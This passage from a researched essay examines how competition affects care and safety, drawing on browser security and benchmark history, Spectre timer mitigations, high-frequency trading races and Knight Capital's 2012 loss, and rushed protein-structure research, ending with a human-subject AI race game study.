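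Mozilla, a non-profit organisation that grew out of Netscape, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. Microsoft's share had dropped to about 85% by the time it released Internet Explorer 7, six days before Firefox 2.0. Lindberg thought that many of Internet Explorer 7's features were inspired by competitors, above all Firefox.

Dean Hachamovitch, the manager whom Lindberg interviewed, explained the gap differently. He said that security had mattered less in 2001, and that when customers asked for more of it in 2003, Microsoft improved the browser through a large update to Windows XP. Customers then wanted more than security, so Microsoft built version 7. This is partly convincing, because Microsoft released the Windows update a few months before Firefox 1.0. It had therefore not neglected the browser entirely, and Firefox was not the only reason for the new work. But customers had far more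 power to ask for improvements once they could switch to another browser.

The five-year gap is consistent with Goettler and Gordon's finding that Intel would have kept innovating without AMD. Intel had to make better chips to persuade people to buy new ones, but Microsoft earned nothing when someone upgraded its free browser. A better browser could even have harmed Microsoft by making web-based software a stronger alternative to Windows, which resembles the replacement effect. The escape-competition effect had driven almost all of Microsoft's work on the browser, and it ended when Netscape was no longer a threat.

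The security record from these years is poor. Schneier's *Internet Explorer Sucks* reports a study that counted the days in 2004 on which each browser had a publicly announced, unfixed flaw that attackers could use over the internet. Internet Explorer had such a flaw on 98% of days, Firefox on 15% and Opera, a smaller Norwegian browser, on 17%. About half of Firefox's days came from a flaw that affected only Macs.

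The journalist Brian Krebs made a similar count for 2006, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Brian Krebs on Internet Explorer Vulnerability Window* (2007). He found that older versions of Internet Explorer had at least one known, unfixed critical flaw with publicly available attack code for 284 days that year. Firefox had one such period, which lasted nine days. Wheeler's *Internet Explorer 7* (2007) quotes Krebs at greater length, adding that criminals were using unfixed Internet Explorer flaws to steal personal and financial data for at least 98 days.

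Internet Explorer's popularity explains some of the difference, since criminals and researchers had the most reason to look for flaws in the browser that most people used. It doesn't explain why Microsoft took so long to fix publicly known flaws. The return of competition did not quickly solve the problem. When Krebs (2012) compared Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome from January 2011 onwards, Internet Explorer was still the only one with critical flaws that attackers had demonstrably exploited before a fix was available. Microsoft acknowledged at least six such flaws.

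### The race in JavaScript speed

Websites use the programming language JavaScript for anything that happens on a page after it loads, such as moving a map or editing a document. In autumn 2006, Google hired the Danish engineer Lars Bak to build a faster JavaScript engine, V8, for a browser that was still secret. It released the browser, Chrome, in September 2008. Google made its money from websites, so it stood to gain from faster browsers no matter who made them.

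A website sends its JavaScript as text. A simple engine interprets the program one step at a time and repeats that work each time a step runs again. A just-in-time compiler translates the program into the processor's own instructions while it is running. Suppose an interpreter needs 50 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for each pass through a loop, while compiled code needs 2 nanoseconds but takes 5 milliseconds to prepare. A million passes take 50 milliseconds with the interpreter and 7 with the compiler. A hundred passes take the interpreter 0.005 milliseconds, far less than the time needed to compile the code. Engines therefore start running code immediately and compile only the parts that run often.

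JavaScript is also awkward to translate because the same line can mean different things. The expression a + b adds two numbers but joins two pieces of text, and the program does not have to specify which type a and b will be. The engine records the types that have occurred so far, compiles a fast version for them and adds a quick check that runs first. If the check fails, the engine switches back to slower code that can handle any type.

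Modern engines have several compilers, and the slower ones produce code that runs faster. In 2023 the V8 team added one called Maglev, which takes about 20 times as long to produce code as V8's basic compiler but is 10 to 100 times quicker than its most thorough one. Maglev raised Chrome's scores on two standard speed tests by 8.2% and 6%.

The total gain is less certain. Google's browser project, Chromium (2018), reported that V8 had become 20 times faster in ten years. BestHub's summary of V8's history gives only a fourfold rise on the V8 Bench benchmark over the same decade. Even the lower figure is a large improvement for a free product.

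Some of the improvement would probably have come without anyone reacting to a rival. Mozilla announced a just-in-time compiler for Firefox in August 2008, shortly before Chrome appeared, and Apple's browser engineers announced theirs in September. The three teams must have been working at the same time, using compiler techniques that researchers had developed for other programming languages.

### When engineers improved the score instead of the browser

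Browser makers used benchmarks to show whose engine was fastest. Engineers found so many ways to tune their browsers for an early test, SunSpider, that the industry stopped recommending it. In 2012, Google released a broader benchmark, Octane. According to V8's *Retiring Octane*, it consisted of 17 tests, including one in which a Microsoft compiler translated its own code. Within days of its release, Mozilla welcomed Octane in *No Single Benchmark for the Web* because new benchmarks push browsers to improve, but warned that no one test could represent the whole web.

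Google retired its Octane JavaScript benchmark in April 2017, after its engineers found that changes which raised Octane scores "often had a detrimental effect on real-world scenarios" (quoted in Softpedia, 2017). eTeknix's *Google Has Retired the Octane JavaScript Benchmark Suite* describes a change involving two comparison operators that raised the score on one test by about 15% but made no difference to real websites. Shoppers had judged processors by clock speed in much the same way, but tuning for Octane was more harmful in one respect, because some of it made ordinary pages slower.

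The V8 team turned to measuring real pages. Apple, Google and Mozilla later worked together on Speedometer 3, a benchmark released in March 2024 that simulates people using web applications, for example by adding items to a to-do list. Major changes need agreement among the browser makers, so no firm can rewrite the test to suit its own engine. The firms still compete for the highest score, but they all benefit from a good test because a bad one leads their engineers to spend time on work that users never notice.

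### From years to weeks

After Chrome arrived, browser makers also began to release new versions much more often. The table gives the main changes.

| Start | Browser | Time between major versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Chrome | 6 weeks |
| 2011 | Firefox | 6 weeks |
| Early 2020 | Firefox | 4 weeks |
| 2021 | Chrome | 4 weeks |
| 27 August 2026 | Microsoft Edge | 2 weeks |
| 1 September 2026 | Firefox | 2 weeks |
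| 8 September 2026 | Chrome | 2 weeks |

Mozilla adopted rapid releases in 2011 to keep pace with Chrome, according to Maruccia, in *Google will start shipping a new Chrome version every two weeks*. Mozilla was then the first of the two to move to a four-week cycle. Its *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019) mentioned requests from its own teams to release features sooner. Google announced a two-week cycle in March 2026, in Mason and Ravichandran's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*. Microsoft and Mozilla announced two-week cycles that summer, and both started them before Google did. Mozilla is treating its version as an experiment, according to Linuxiac's *Firefox to Test a Two-Week Release Cycle Starting in September*.

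Shorter gaps between releases do not mean that browsers improve faster. Microsoft's *Faster updates, enterprise-friendly schedule* (2026) explains that each Edge release now has about half as much new content as before, and Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) says that Firefox will not get twice as many features. Mozilla had already been releasing extra updates between versions, as many as six for Firefox 152.

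More frequent releases improve safety mainly by delivering fixes sooner. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix and work out the flaw before most users receive the update. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, want to keep this gap short, particularly now that AI tools are finding more flaws. If fixes are ready at random times and wait for the next major version, shortening the interval between versions from four weeks to two cuts the average wait from two weeks to one. The gain is smaller for urgent fixes, because Google has released weekly security updates since 2023.

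Frequent releases give people whose products depend on the browser less time to test. BlogGeek.me's *Chrome moves to a 2 week release cycle* warned developers of video-calling services that their testing time had halved, in a month when changes to Google's code had already caused trouble for several of them. Google and Microsoft both offer organisations a slower schedule, and Edge's delivers new features every eight weeks. Microsoft supplies critical security fixes on both schedules, so customers on the slower one can be cautious about new features without waiting longer for those fixes.

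### The response to Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a design flaw in modern processors that a malicious website could use to steal data. The flaw came from a technique for making processors faster. When a program reaches a check, such as whether it may read a piece of memory, the processor guesses the answer and carries on. If the guess is wrong, the processor undoes the work, but any data it fetched stays in the cache and is quicker to read afterwards.

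WebKit, the Apple-led project behind the Safari browser, has explained how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker's code gets the processor to guess that it may read a secret, and then to fetch one of two items from memory depending on whether one bit of the secret is 0 or 1. The processor cancels the read and the fetch, but the fetched item stays in the cache. The code then times a read of each item, and the faster one reveals the bit. Repeating this reveals more of the secret.

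The attack needs a precise clock, and browsers gave websites two. One was a timer accurate to 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). The other was SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets two parts of a program share memory, so one can count continuously while the other reads the count like a stopwatch. All four major browser makers disabled SharedArrayBuffer and made the timer less precise.

| Browser | First changes in 2018 | Timer precision after the changes |
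|---|---|---|
| Edge | 3 January | 20 microseconds, with random variation |
| Firefox | 4 January | 20 microseconds at first, later 2 milliseconds, then 1 millisecond with random variation |
| Chrome | 5 January | 100 microseconds, with random variation |
| Safari | 8 January | 1 millisecond |

Browser makers made their timers less precise in response to Spectre without a common rule, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The danger fell mainly on each maker's own users, and a firm that kept its precise timer would have had the browser that was easiest to attack. Each firm therefore had good reason to act whatever its rivals did, so this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Spectre is a poor guide to cases where a firm would lose its lead by being cautious, including the 2026 proposals for AI companies to slow down together.

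Disabling the features also did little harm. The Chrome developer BradN (2018), in *Disabling SharedArrayBuffer*, believed that relatively few sites used the feature. WebKit added a separate protection that limited which memory a website's code could reach, and measured no slowdown on two benchmarks and less than 2.5% on a third. The firms expected the removal to be temporary. Google restored SharedArrayBuffer on desktop computers in July 2018, once Chrome kept different websites in separate processes, which left much less for an attacker to steal.

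Each firm could easily see what the others were doing. Mozilla and Microsoft announced their changes to Firefox and Edge on the same day (*Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack*, 2018; Hazen, *Mitigating speculative execution side-channel attacks in Microsoft Edge and Internet Explorer*, 2018). Two days later, Catanzaro sent WebKit's developers a list of their competitors' announcements (*Meltdown and Spectre attacks*, 2018). Anyone could check the announced changes, because a simple web page can measure a browser's timer. Mozilla's testers used such a page to check Firefox's change, which Mozilla had rushed out because the disclosure came sooner than expected (dveditz, *Reduce precision of performance.now() to 20us*).

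Restraint became harder when one firm went further than the others. After Mozilla reduced Firefox's timer precision to 2 milliseconds, Mark Rejhon complained in *Unanticipated security/usability degradation from precision-lowering of performance.now() to 2ms* that a ball moving at about 60 miles an hour in a game could appear two inches out of place. Another developer threatened to tell Firefox users to play on Chrome instead. Mozilla changed the precision to 1 millisecond and added random variation. It may have done so partly for security, since critics had pointed out that attackers could recover precise times from a coarse clock that ticked at regular intervals.

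In 2021 browser developers outside Apple proposed a common timer precision of 100 microseconds for pages without extra protection. Niwa (2021), in *Request for position*, refused on behalf of WebKit, Apple's browser engine, because WebKit's research had found 100 microseconds too precise to stop the attacks. Safari's timer stayed at 1 millisecond.

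## High-speed trading: spending to be microseconds faster

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares and other financial products within fractions of a second. From 2010 onwards they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cables and radio links that brought them prices a few thousandths of a second sooner. A faster trading link is valuable mainly because rivals' links are slower, while a faster processor or browser is useful to its owner whatever anyone else has. This makes the rivalry in trading much closer to a military arms race than the rivalries over chips and browsers are. It is also easier to measure, because exchanges record the exact time of every order.

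### How the fastest trader takes an out-of-date price

The E-mini is a futures contract that trades near Chicago and follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A fund called SPY follows the same index but trades on exchanges whose computers are in New Jersey. The two prices should move together, and the E-mini usually moves first.

Much of the selling and buying in New Jersey involves market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell and that live off the difference between their two prices. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 SPY shares at $200.00 when the E-mini jumps, so that the shares are now worth $200.05. The offer, or quote, has become stale. With invented times, the rest happens like this:

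1. The news reaches trader A in New Jersey after 4.10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), the market maker after 4.15 and trader B after 4.20.
2. A's computer immediately orders 1,000 shares at $200.00. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so A gets all of them and can sell them for $50 more than they cost.
3. The market maker's instruction to cancel the offer arrives 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) after A's order, when there is nothing left to cancel.
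4. B's order arrives another 50 microseconds later, finds no shares at $200.00 and earns nothing.

In latency arbitrage, firms race to trade on stale quotes. Latency is the delay before information arrives and a computer acts on it. Each race has a finish, but firms run these races all day and keep competing to own the fastest equipment. Market makers who expect to lose some of the races protect themselves with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else.

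### More than $500 million for three milliseconds

Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured how quickly trading in New Jersey responded to price changes in Chicago on 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012. They found that about a fifth of all trading in SPY was a direct response to a change in the E-mini's price. Over that period, the one-way delay between the two markets fell by about 3 milliseconds.

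| Link | Approximate start | One-way time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fibre-optic cables | Before April 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 |
| Spread Networks' shorter cable | August 2010 | 6.65 |
| At least 15 private microwave networks | 2011–2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 |
| Best microwave link that the researchers expected | Not yet built in 2013 | 4.03 |
| Limit set by the speed of light | | 3.93 |

Spread Networks' cable reportedly cost about $300 million. Microwave links soon overtook it, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. Each link cost only about $8 million, but around 20 organisations had built or were building one. Laughlin and colleagues put the total cost of the improvements, including five years of operation, at over $500 million.

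Only a tiny gain in speed remained. The Chicago and New Jersey markets are about 730 miles apart, according to *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), and nothing can cover that distance in less than 3.93 milliseconds. Yet Laughlin and colleagues found that some reactions in New Jersey came before light could have arrived from Chicago. They suggested that firms had begun to predict Chicago price changes, or that firms trading in both places were using synchronised clocks to time their orders.

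Firms found other delays to remove. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes trading programs built into hardware, equipment on the rooftops of exchanges, and a plan for dedicated satellite links between continents. By then, traders had gone from measuring time in milliseconds to measuring it in microseconds and even nanoseconds.

### Why faster trading did not use up the profit

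In most markets, more competition for the same opportunity makes it less profitable. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, looked for this effect in the E-mini and SPY, using exchange price records accurate to the millisecond. They found that the profit from a typical gap between the two prices hardly changed from 2005 to 2011, even though the time before someone closed it fell from 97 milliseconds to 7.

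The size of a gap depends on how far the price in Chicago jumps before anyone in New Jersey has reacted, so extra speed affects who gets the money but not how much there is. Budish and colleagues estimated that this pair of products was worth about $75 million a year to the winners. They also showed that there would still be a profit if every firm received the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, because the exchange would still have to put one order first.

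Suppose two equally fast firms share $20 million a year from stale quotes, and a new link costs $4 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race. The figures below are invented annual profits in millions of dollars.

| | Firm B keeps its old link | Firm B buys the new link |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its old link** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 16 |
| **Firm A buys the new link** | A 16, B 0 | A 6, B 6 |

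Buying the link makes each firm $6 million better off whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each still wins half the races, but now earns $6 million instead of $10 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms would buy at any price below $10 million, so the two links together could cost almost the whole $20 million. When someone builds a faster link, the firms face the same choice again, so the arms race continues even though neither is ahead.

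Market makers lose the same $20 million throughout. The public's gain from the spending is that prices in New Jersey are correct a little sooner. Computerised trading as a whole has helped investors far more, by making trading much cheaper. But most of that fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as Aquilina and colleagues note, before firms built the links in the table of transmission times.

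### Counting the races in London

Economists had struggled to measure the cost of latency arbitrage because the usual market records show only successful orders and cancellations. In the example above, they would show A's purchase but not the failed attempts by the market maker and B. Aquilina and colleagues were able to study failed attempts too, because the UK's Financial Conduct Authority required the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message between traders and the exchange. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering shares in the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

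They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them tried to take the quote. The others could be trying to take it too, or to cancel it.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first.

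The last condition needed a time limit. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 to respond. At that speed, a message that arrived 100 microseconds after the first must have been a response to the same news, so it counted as part of a race. A message that arrived 300 microseconds after the first was excluded because it might have been a response to the first trader.

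A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had about one race a minute. The first loser was on average 79 microseconds behind the winner, and the most common margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races took up less than a twentieth of a second per share per day but accounted for 22% of the value traded in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. Market makers managed to cancel their quotes in time in only about one race in ten.

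The average race was worth only about £2. Across all trading, the races cost about 42p for every £10,000 traded, which a household saving for retirement would not notice. Large investors might. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that removing latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading against market makers' quotes by 17%. They estimated the total cost at about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

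The global figure is much less certain than the British one because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange. It ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race could last. It leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, so the full amount could be larger. The figure measures the money traders compete for, most of which passes from some traders to others. Society loses only what firms spend on trying to win the $5 billion, plus any useful trades that the higher costs discourage.

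### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. It had installed the software a few days earlier, for the opening day of a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set out what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

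The new programme was for small investors' orders. To take part, Knight had to change its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. It used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. The old function had counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not test Power Peg again. Switching the setting on would therefore start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code, and the function would not stop when the customer's order was complete.

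Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician forgot one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, Power Peg started running on the eighth server and sent orders over and over. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

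The SEC identified several checks that could have prevented the loss or limited it:

- Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and had no written procedure for installing code on the router.
- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- An automated system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as warnings and nobody acted on them.
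- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.
- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The failure nearly bankrupted Knight, which also paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight did more than half the trading in 37 companies' shares while their prices moved by over 10%, so some other investors got much worse prices than they would have otherwise, and others got better ones. The harm to those investors was a hazard externality, although Knight bore most of the damage itself.

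The SEC did not find that Knight had rushed, or that it had skipped any check to be ready in time. The SEC had approved the exchange's programme only on 3 July, 29 days before it opened, and Knight started installing the code five days before the deadline. But a second person could have checked the eight servers without delaying anything, and most of the weaknesses were much older. Knight had left the dangerous code in place for nine years. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and it fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems had enough protection.

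The SEC's order is therefore good evidence of long neglect but only weak evidence of haste. It does not address whether rivals' plans influenced Knight. Speed did matter in another way. The SEC warned that fast automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme one, and a human trader who misunderstood 212 orders could not have made 4 million trades before someone intervened.

### Two rules that make speed worthless

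Neither trading firm in the two-firm example can escape the race by refusing to buy the faster link, but an exchange can make the link less valuable. The American exchange IEX does this with a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, explains that IEX's software monitors prices on other exchanges using data that does not pass through the coil. When the software detects that a price is about to move against a market maker, it changes or cancels the stale quote before the delayed orders arrive. The delay would not work without this software, because the fastest orders would still arrive first.

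Suppose a price changes on another exchange, and the news takes 200 microseconds to reach both IEX and a fast trader next door. The trader orders at once, but the order has to go through the coil and arrives 550 microseconds after the price change, so IEX has had about 350 microseconds to correct the quote. A trader who pays for a link that is 5 microseconds faster arrives after 545 microseconds and still finds no outdated quote to trade against.

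Budish and colleagues propose a more thorough change, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, instead of handling them one by one. A 5-microsecond advantage would matter only if the news arrived in the last few microseconds of a batch, about once in 20,000 times. In nearly every other case, the market maker would have time to cancel.

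Even if the market maker failed to cancel, the fastest trader would gain little, because traders would compete on price instead of speed. In the earlier example, A and B would both have bid for the 1,000 shares in the same auction. The higher bidder would get them, so each would raise its bid until the price was close to $200.05, and the market maker would lose almost nothing. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batches would probably make markets less prone to sudden small crashes, because more shares would be on offer at each price.

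### Objections and results

The most detailed objections to IEX's delay come from Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-frequency traders and market makers. In September 2025 the SEC allowed IEX to use the delay on a new exchange for options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share at a set price). Citadel asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision and lost in May 2026.

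Citadel argued that the rule is one-sided. IEX's software acts when a stale quote would lose a market maker money, but not when it would earn the market maker an unusually large profit. The court accepted that the rule treats market makers differently, but thought this reasonable because they must keep quoting prices for a huge number of options, and because other investors should benefit from the better prices market makers can afford to offer when they face less risk.

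Citadel also objected that investors would see a price, try to trade at it and find it gone. Rosenbaum replied that an order has not reached the exchange until it leaves the coil, and that market makers on any exchange can cancel a quote before an order arrives. IEX estimated that its software would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or about a quarter of a second. For some options the figure could reach 0.2%, about 47 seconds.

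Citadel wanted the SEC to count the orders affected instead of the time, and it had a point. On IEX's stock exchange, 24% of trading took place during the 0.007% of the day when the software detected that a price was about to change. The courts took this as a sign that fast traders were targeting those moments, which is very probably right. But it also means a rule covering a tiny part of the day can affect a large part of the trading, so the percentage of time alone cannot show how many ordinary investors the rule affects.

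The judges had to decide only whether the SEC had acted reasonably, not whether the delay helps investors. The SEC relied largely on comments from interested parties. Five options market makers said that latency arbitrage was a costly problem. One was spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses, and another, Volant Trading, said that the arms race had driven it out of the business. IEX pointed out that the gap between market makers' buying and selling prices for options had almost doubled in ten years, though other things could have caused that. The court also cited a figure of $5 billion a year for investors' losses, but this appears to be Aquilina and colleagues' estimate from the London data, not separate evidence.

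Traders have at least been willing to use an exchange with a delay. IEX opened its stock exchange in 2016 and by the third quarter of 2026 handled over 4% of all American share trading, according to the clearing house OCC (2026). But about 96% of trading takes place elsewhere, so a firm that gave up its fastest links because of IEX would lose races on the other markets. One exchange's delay protects the quotes on that exchange but does little to end the spending on speed. IEX's options exchange opened on 2 October 2026, too recently to show whether market makers there offer better prices.

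Batch auctions have been tested less. Aquilina and colleagues based their estimate of a 17% saving on data from continuous trading in London, not on results from an exchange that had adopted batch auctions. Exchanges have a reason not to try them, because they sell fast data and space for traders' computers beside their own, and both would be worth less if speed stopped mattering. An exchange that acted alone would also have to persuade traders to wait for its auctions while prices moved elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for many years before switching to continuous trading in March 2020. Its auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the interval that Budish and colleagues suggest, so the switch is weak evidence about whether auctions at much shorter intervals would work.

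## Protein structures and laboratory games: measuring whether rivalry costs care

A single failure, such as Intel's recalled chip or Knight Capital's faulty software, rarely shows how much a rival contributed to it. A better test needs many similar pieces of work, a score for the quality of each, and a way to compare people under more and less pressure. Economists found all three in structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the shape of a protein. The scientists' work was worse where they expected more competition. Other researchers have put pairs of people into an artificial technology race, but the evidence from it is weaker, and the researchers' main predictions failed.

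### How to score a protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a particular shape. The shape affects what the protein does in the body and which drugs can bind to it. To find the shape, most structural biologists grow a crystal from many copies of the protein, fire X-rays at the crystal and record the resulting pattern of spots. They then build a model of where the atoms are and adjust it until it fits the pattern. Extra time can produce a better crystal or model, so a scientist who stops early usually gets a worse result.

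Journals require scientists to upload their finished structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive's software calculates or checks three measures of quality, which leaves authors no room to flatter their own work:

- Resolution is the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms, scientists can make out individual atoms. Above 4, the positions they give for single atoms are meaningless.
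- R-free measures how well the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
- Ramachandran outliers are amino acids with unrealistic bond angles, which usually mean that the model contains a mistake.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, combined the three measures into one index of how well scientists had done the work. They also estimated how attractive each project had looked at the start, which they called its potential, by predicting how often other papers would cite the structure in its first three years. The predictions used only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of papers already written about it. They explain only about 18% of the variation in citations, but they pick out the proteins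 that many teams would want to solve first.

### Faster and worse

Hill and Stein compared high-potential protein structures, those at the 90th percentile, with low-potential ones at the 10th. Their main sample was about 16,000 structures from university and company laboratories, each the first of its kind in the archive. High-potential structures were over 60% more likely to be in a race, meaning a second team had uploaded the same structure before the first team's became public. Scientists finished them about two and a half months, or 11%, sooner. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter.

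Larger proteins are usually harder to solve, but adjusting for size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap is not mainly due to important proteins being harder. The same laboratory heads also did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their other ones, so the gap does not arise merely because careless scientists choose famous proteins.

A comparison with structural genomics groups gives better evidence that competition was responsible. These publicly funded consortia try to cover as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have much less reason to worry about being first. The two groups did about equally well on the least important proteins, but between low and high potential, the consortia's quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations and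 other laboratories' by 0.65. If difficulty alone explained the decline, it should be as large for the consortia as for everyone else.

Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the consortia may also care a little about being first. But it could be too high, since the consortia chose their own targets and may have avoided the hardest of the important proteins. The consortia also finished more than a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom had a paper to write, so a short project was not always rushed.

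Structures that were actually in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, which fits the argument less well than the other results do. Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and in a secretive field they seldom know whether those rivals exist. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on indirect comparisons.

A survey experiment avoids that problem. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival team was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. The first group planned to spend 17 months on the project, and the second planned to spend 11. The second group's overall score for planned checks was only 3.4% lower, although its scores for repeating the main experiment and running extra ones were between 5% and 10% lower. They may have intended to save most of the time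 by working harder or putting other projects aside, or they may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers, but only about 8% of the nearly 100,000 people contacted completed the survey.

### Who pays for a rushed structure

Haste does little harm when others can easily add to the work. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of proteins from the eggs of over 700 bird species. If he had published a year earlier with half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Browser makers can likewise add a missing feature in the next version.

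Improving a protein structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. In Hill and Stein's example, a careful scientist reaches a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year, while a hurried one reaches 3.0 in six months. A second scientist who wants 2.5 then has to spend a full year, so the two spend 18 months on work that one could have done in 12. The difference in resolution matters to drug designers, who need about 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed that threshold.

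Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the best version of a structure appeared on average 4.1 years after the first. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The range is wide because they were unsure how many repeats were meant to improve on earlier work and how much each one cost. Some teams would probably have repeated structures anyway as equipment improved, which would make the true cost of racing lower, but the estimate also leaves out the cost of delays to drug research.

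Intel had to recall its faulty chips, but a scientist who is first to publish a protein structure keeps the credit even if the structure is poor, and others pay to improve it. That cost to others is a hazard externality, so scientists have less reason than Intel had to slow down after a mistake.

Structural biologists once had an informal rule against this kind of race. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually left it to finish the work. Competition could still speed up the uncertain early stage, but the winner then had time to be careful. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Some journals have since tried to reduce the advantage of publishing first by promising to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival's has just appeared.

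### How much scientists lose by coming second

Scientists say they have been "scooped" when a rival publishes their discovery first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the harm to scooped teams in 1,611 races to determine protein structures between 1999 and 2017. The archive of these structures keeps each new one hidden for some months after a team uploads it, so Hill and Stein could find cases in which two teams had independently finished the same structure.

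Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, but still 44% of the two papers' combined total. When a little-known laboratory beat a famous one, it still received only 46% of their combined citations.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen. The scientists greatly overestimated both the risk and the cost.

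| | Scientists' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a scoop between submission and publication** | 27% | 3% |
| **Chance of still publishing after a scoop** | 67% | 85% |
| **Citations lost** | 59% | 21% |

The archive figures come from teams that had finished their work when they lost, so they leave out those who gave up earlier. But the survey asked about a paper that was already complete, and when Hill and Stein compared the scientists' answers with the most similar cases, the answers were still too pessimistic.

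The model in *Race to the Bottom* can show how much this pessimism might matter. Its scientists choose how long to work by weighing quality against the risk that a rival publishes first. Suppose a project reaches 63% of its possible quality after one year and 86% after two, and credit loses about 10% of its value for each year of waiting. There is a 50% chance of a rival, who may have started up to a year earlier or later. These figures are invented, but the two penalties in the table come from the archive and the survey.

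| Expected penalty for coming second | Time each scientist spends | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| **No rival** | 2.4 years | 91% |
| **21% of the credit** | 2.0 years | 87% |
| **59% of the credit** | 1.5 years | 79% |

In this example, the exaggerated part of the fear lowers quality nearly twice as much as the real penalty does. Better information about what losers lose could therefore make scientists more careful without any change in the rewards. However, scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the drop was larger for those early in their careers.

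### An artificial technology race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the same conflict between speed and care in an online game. The results did not support the hypotheses they had registered before collecting data. They had expected people to take fewer risks when the maximum danger rose from 60% to 90%, but people took risks equally often in both cases. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not.

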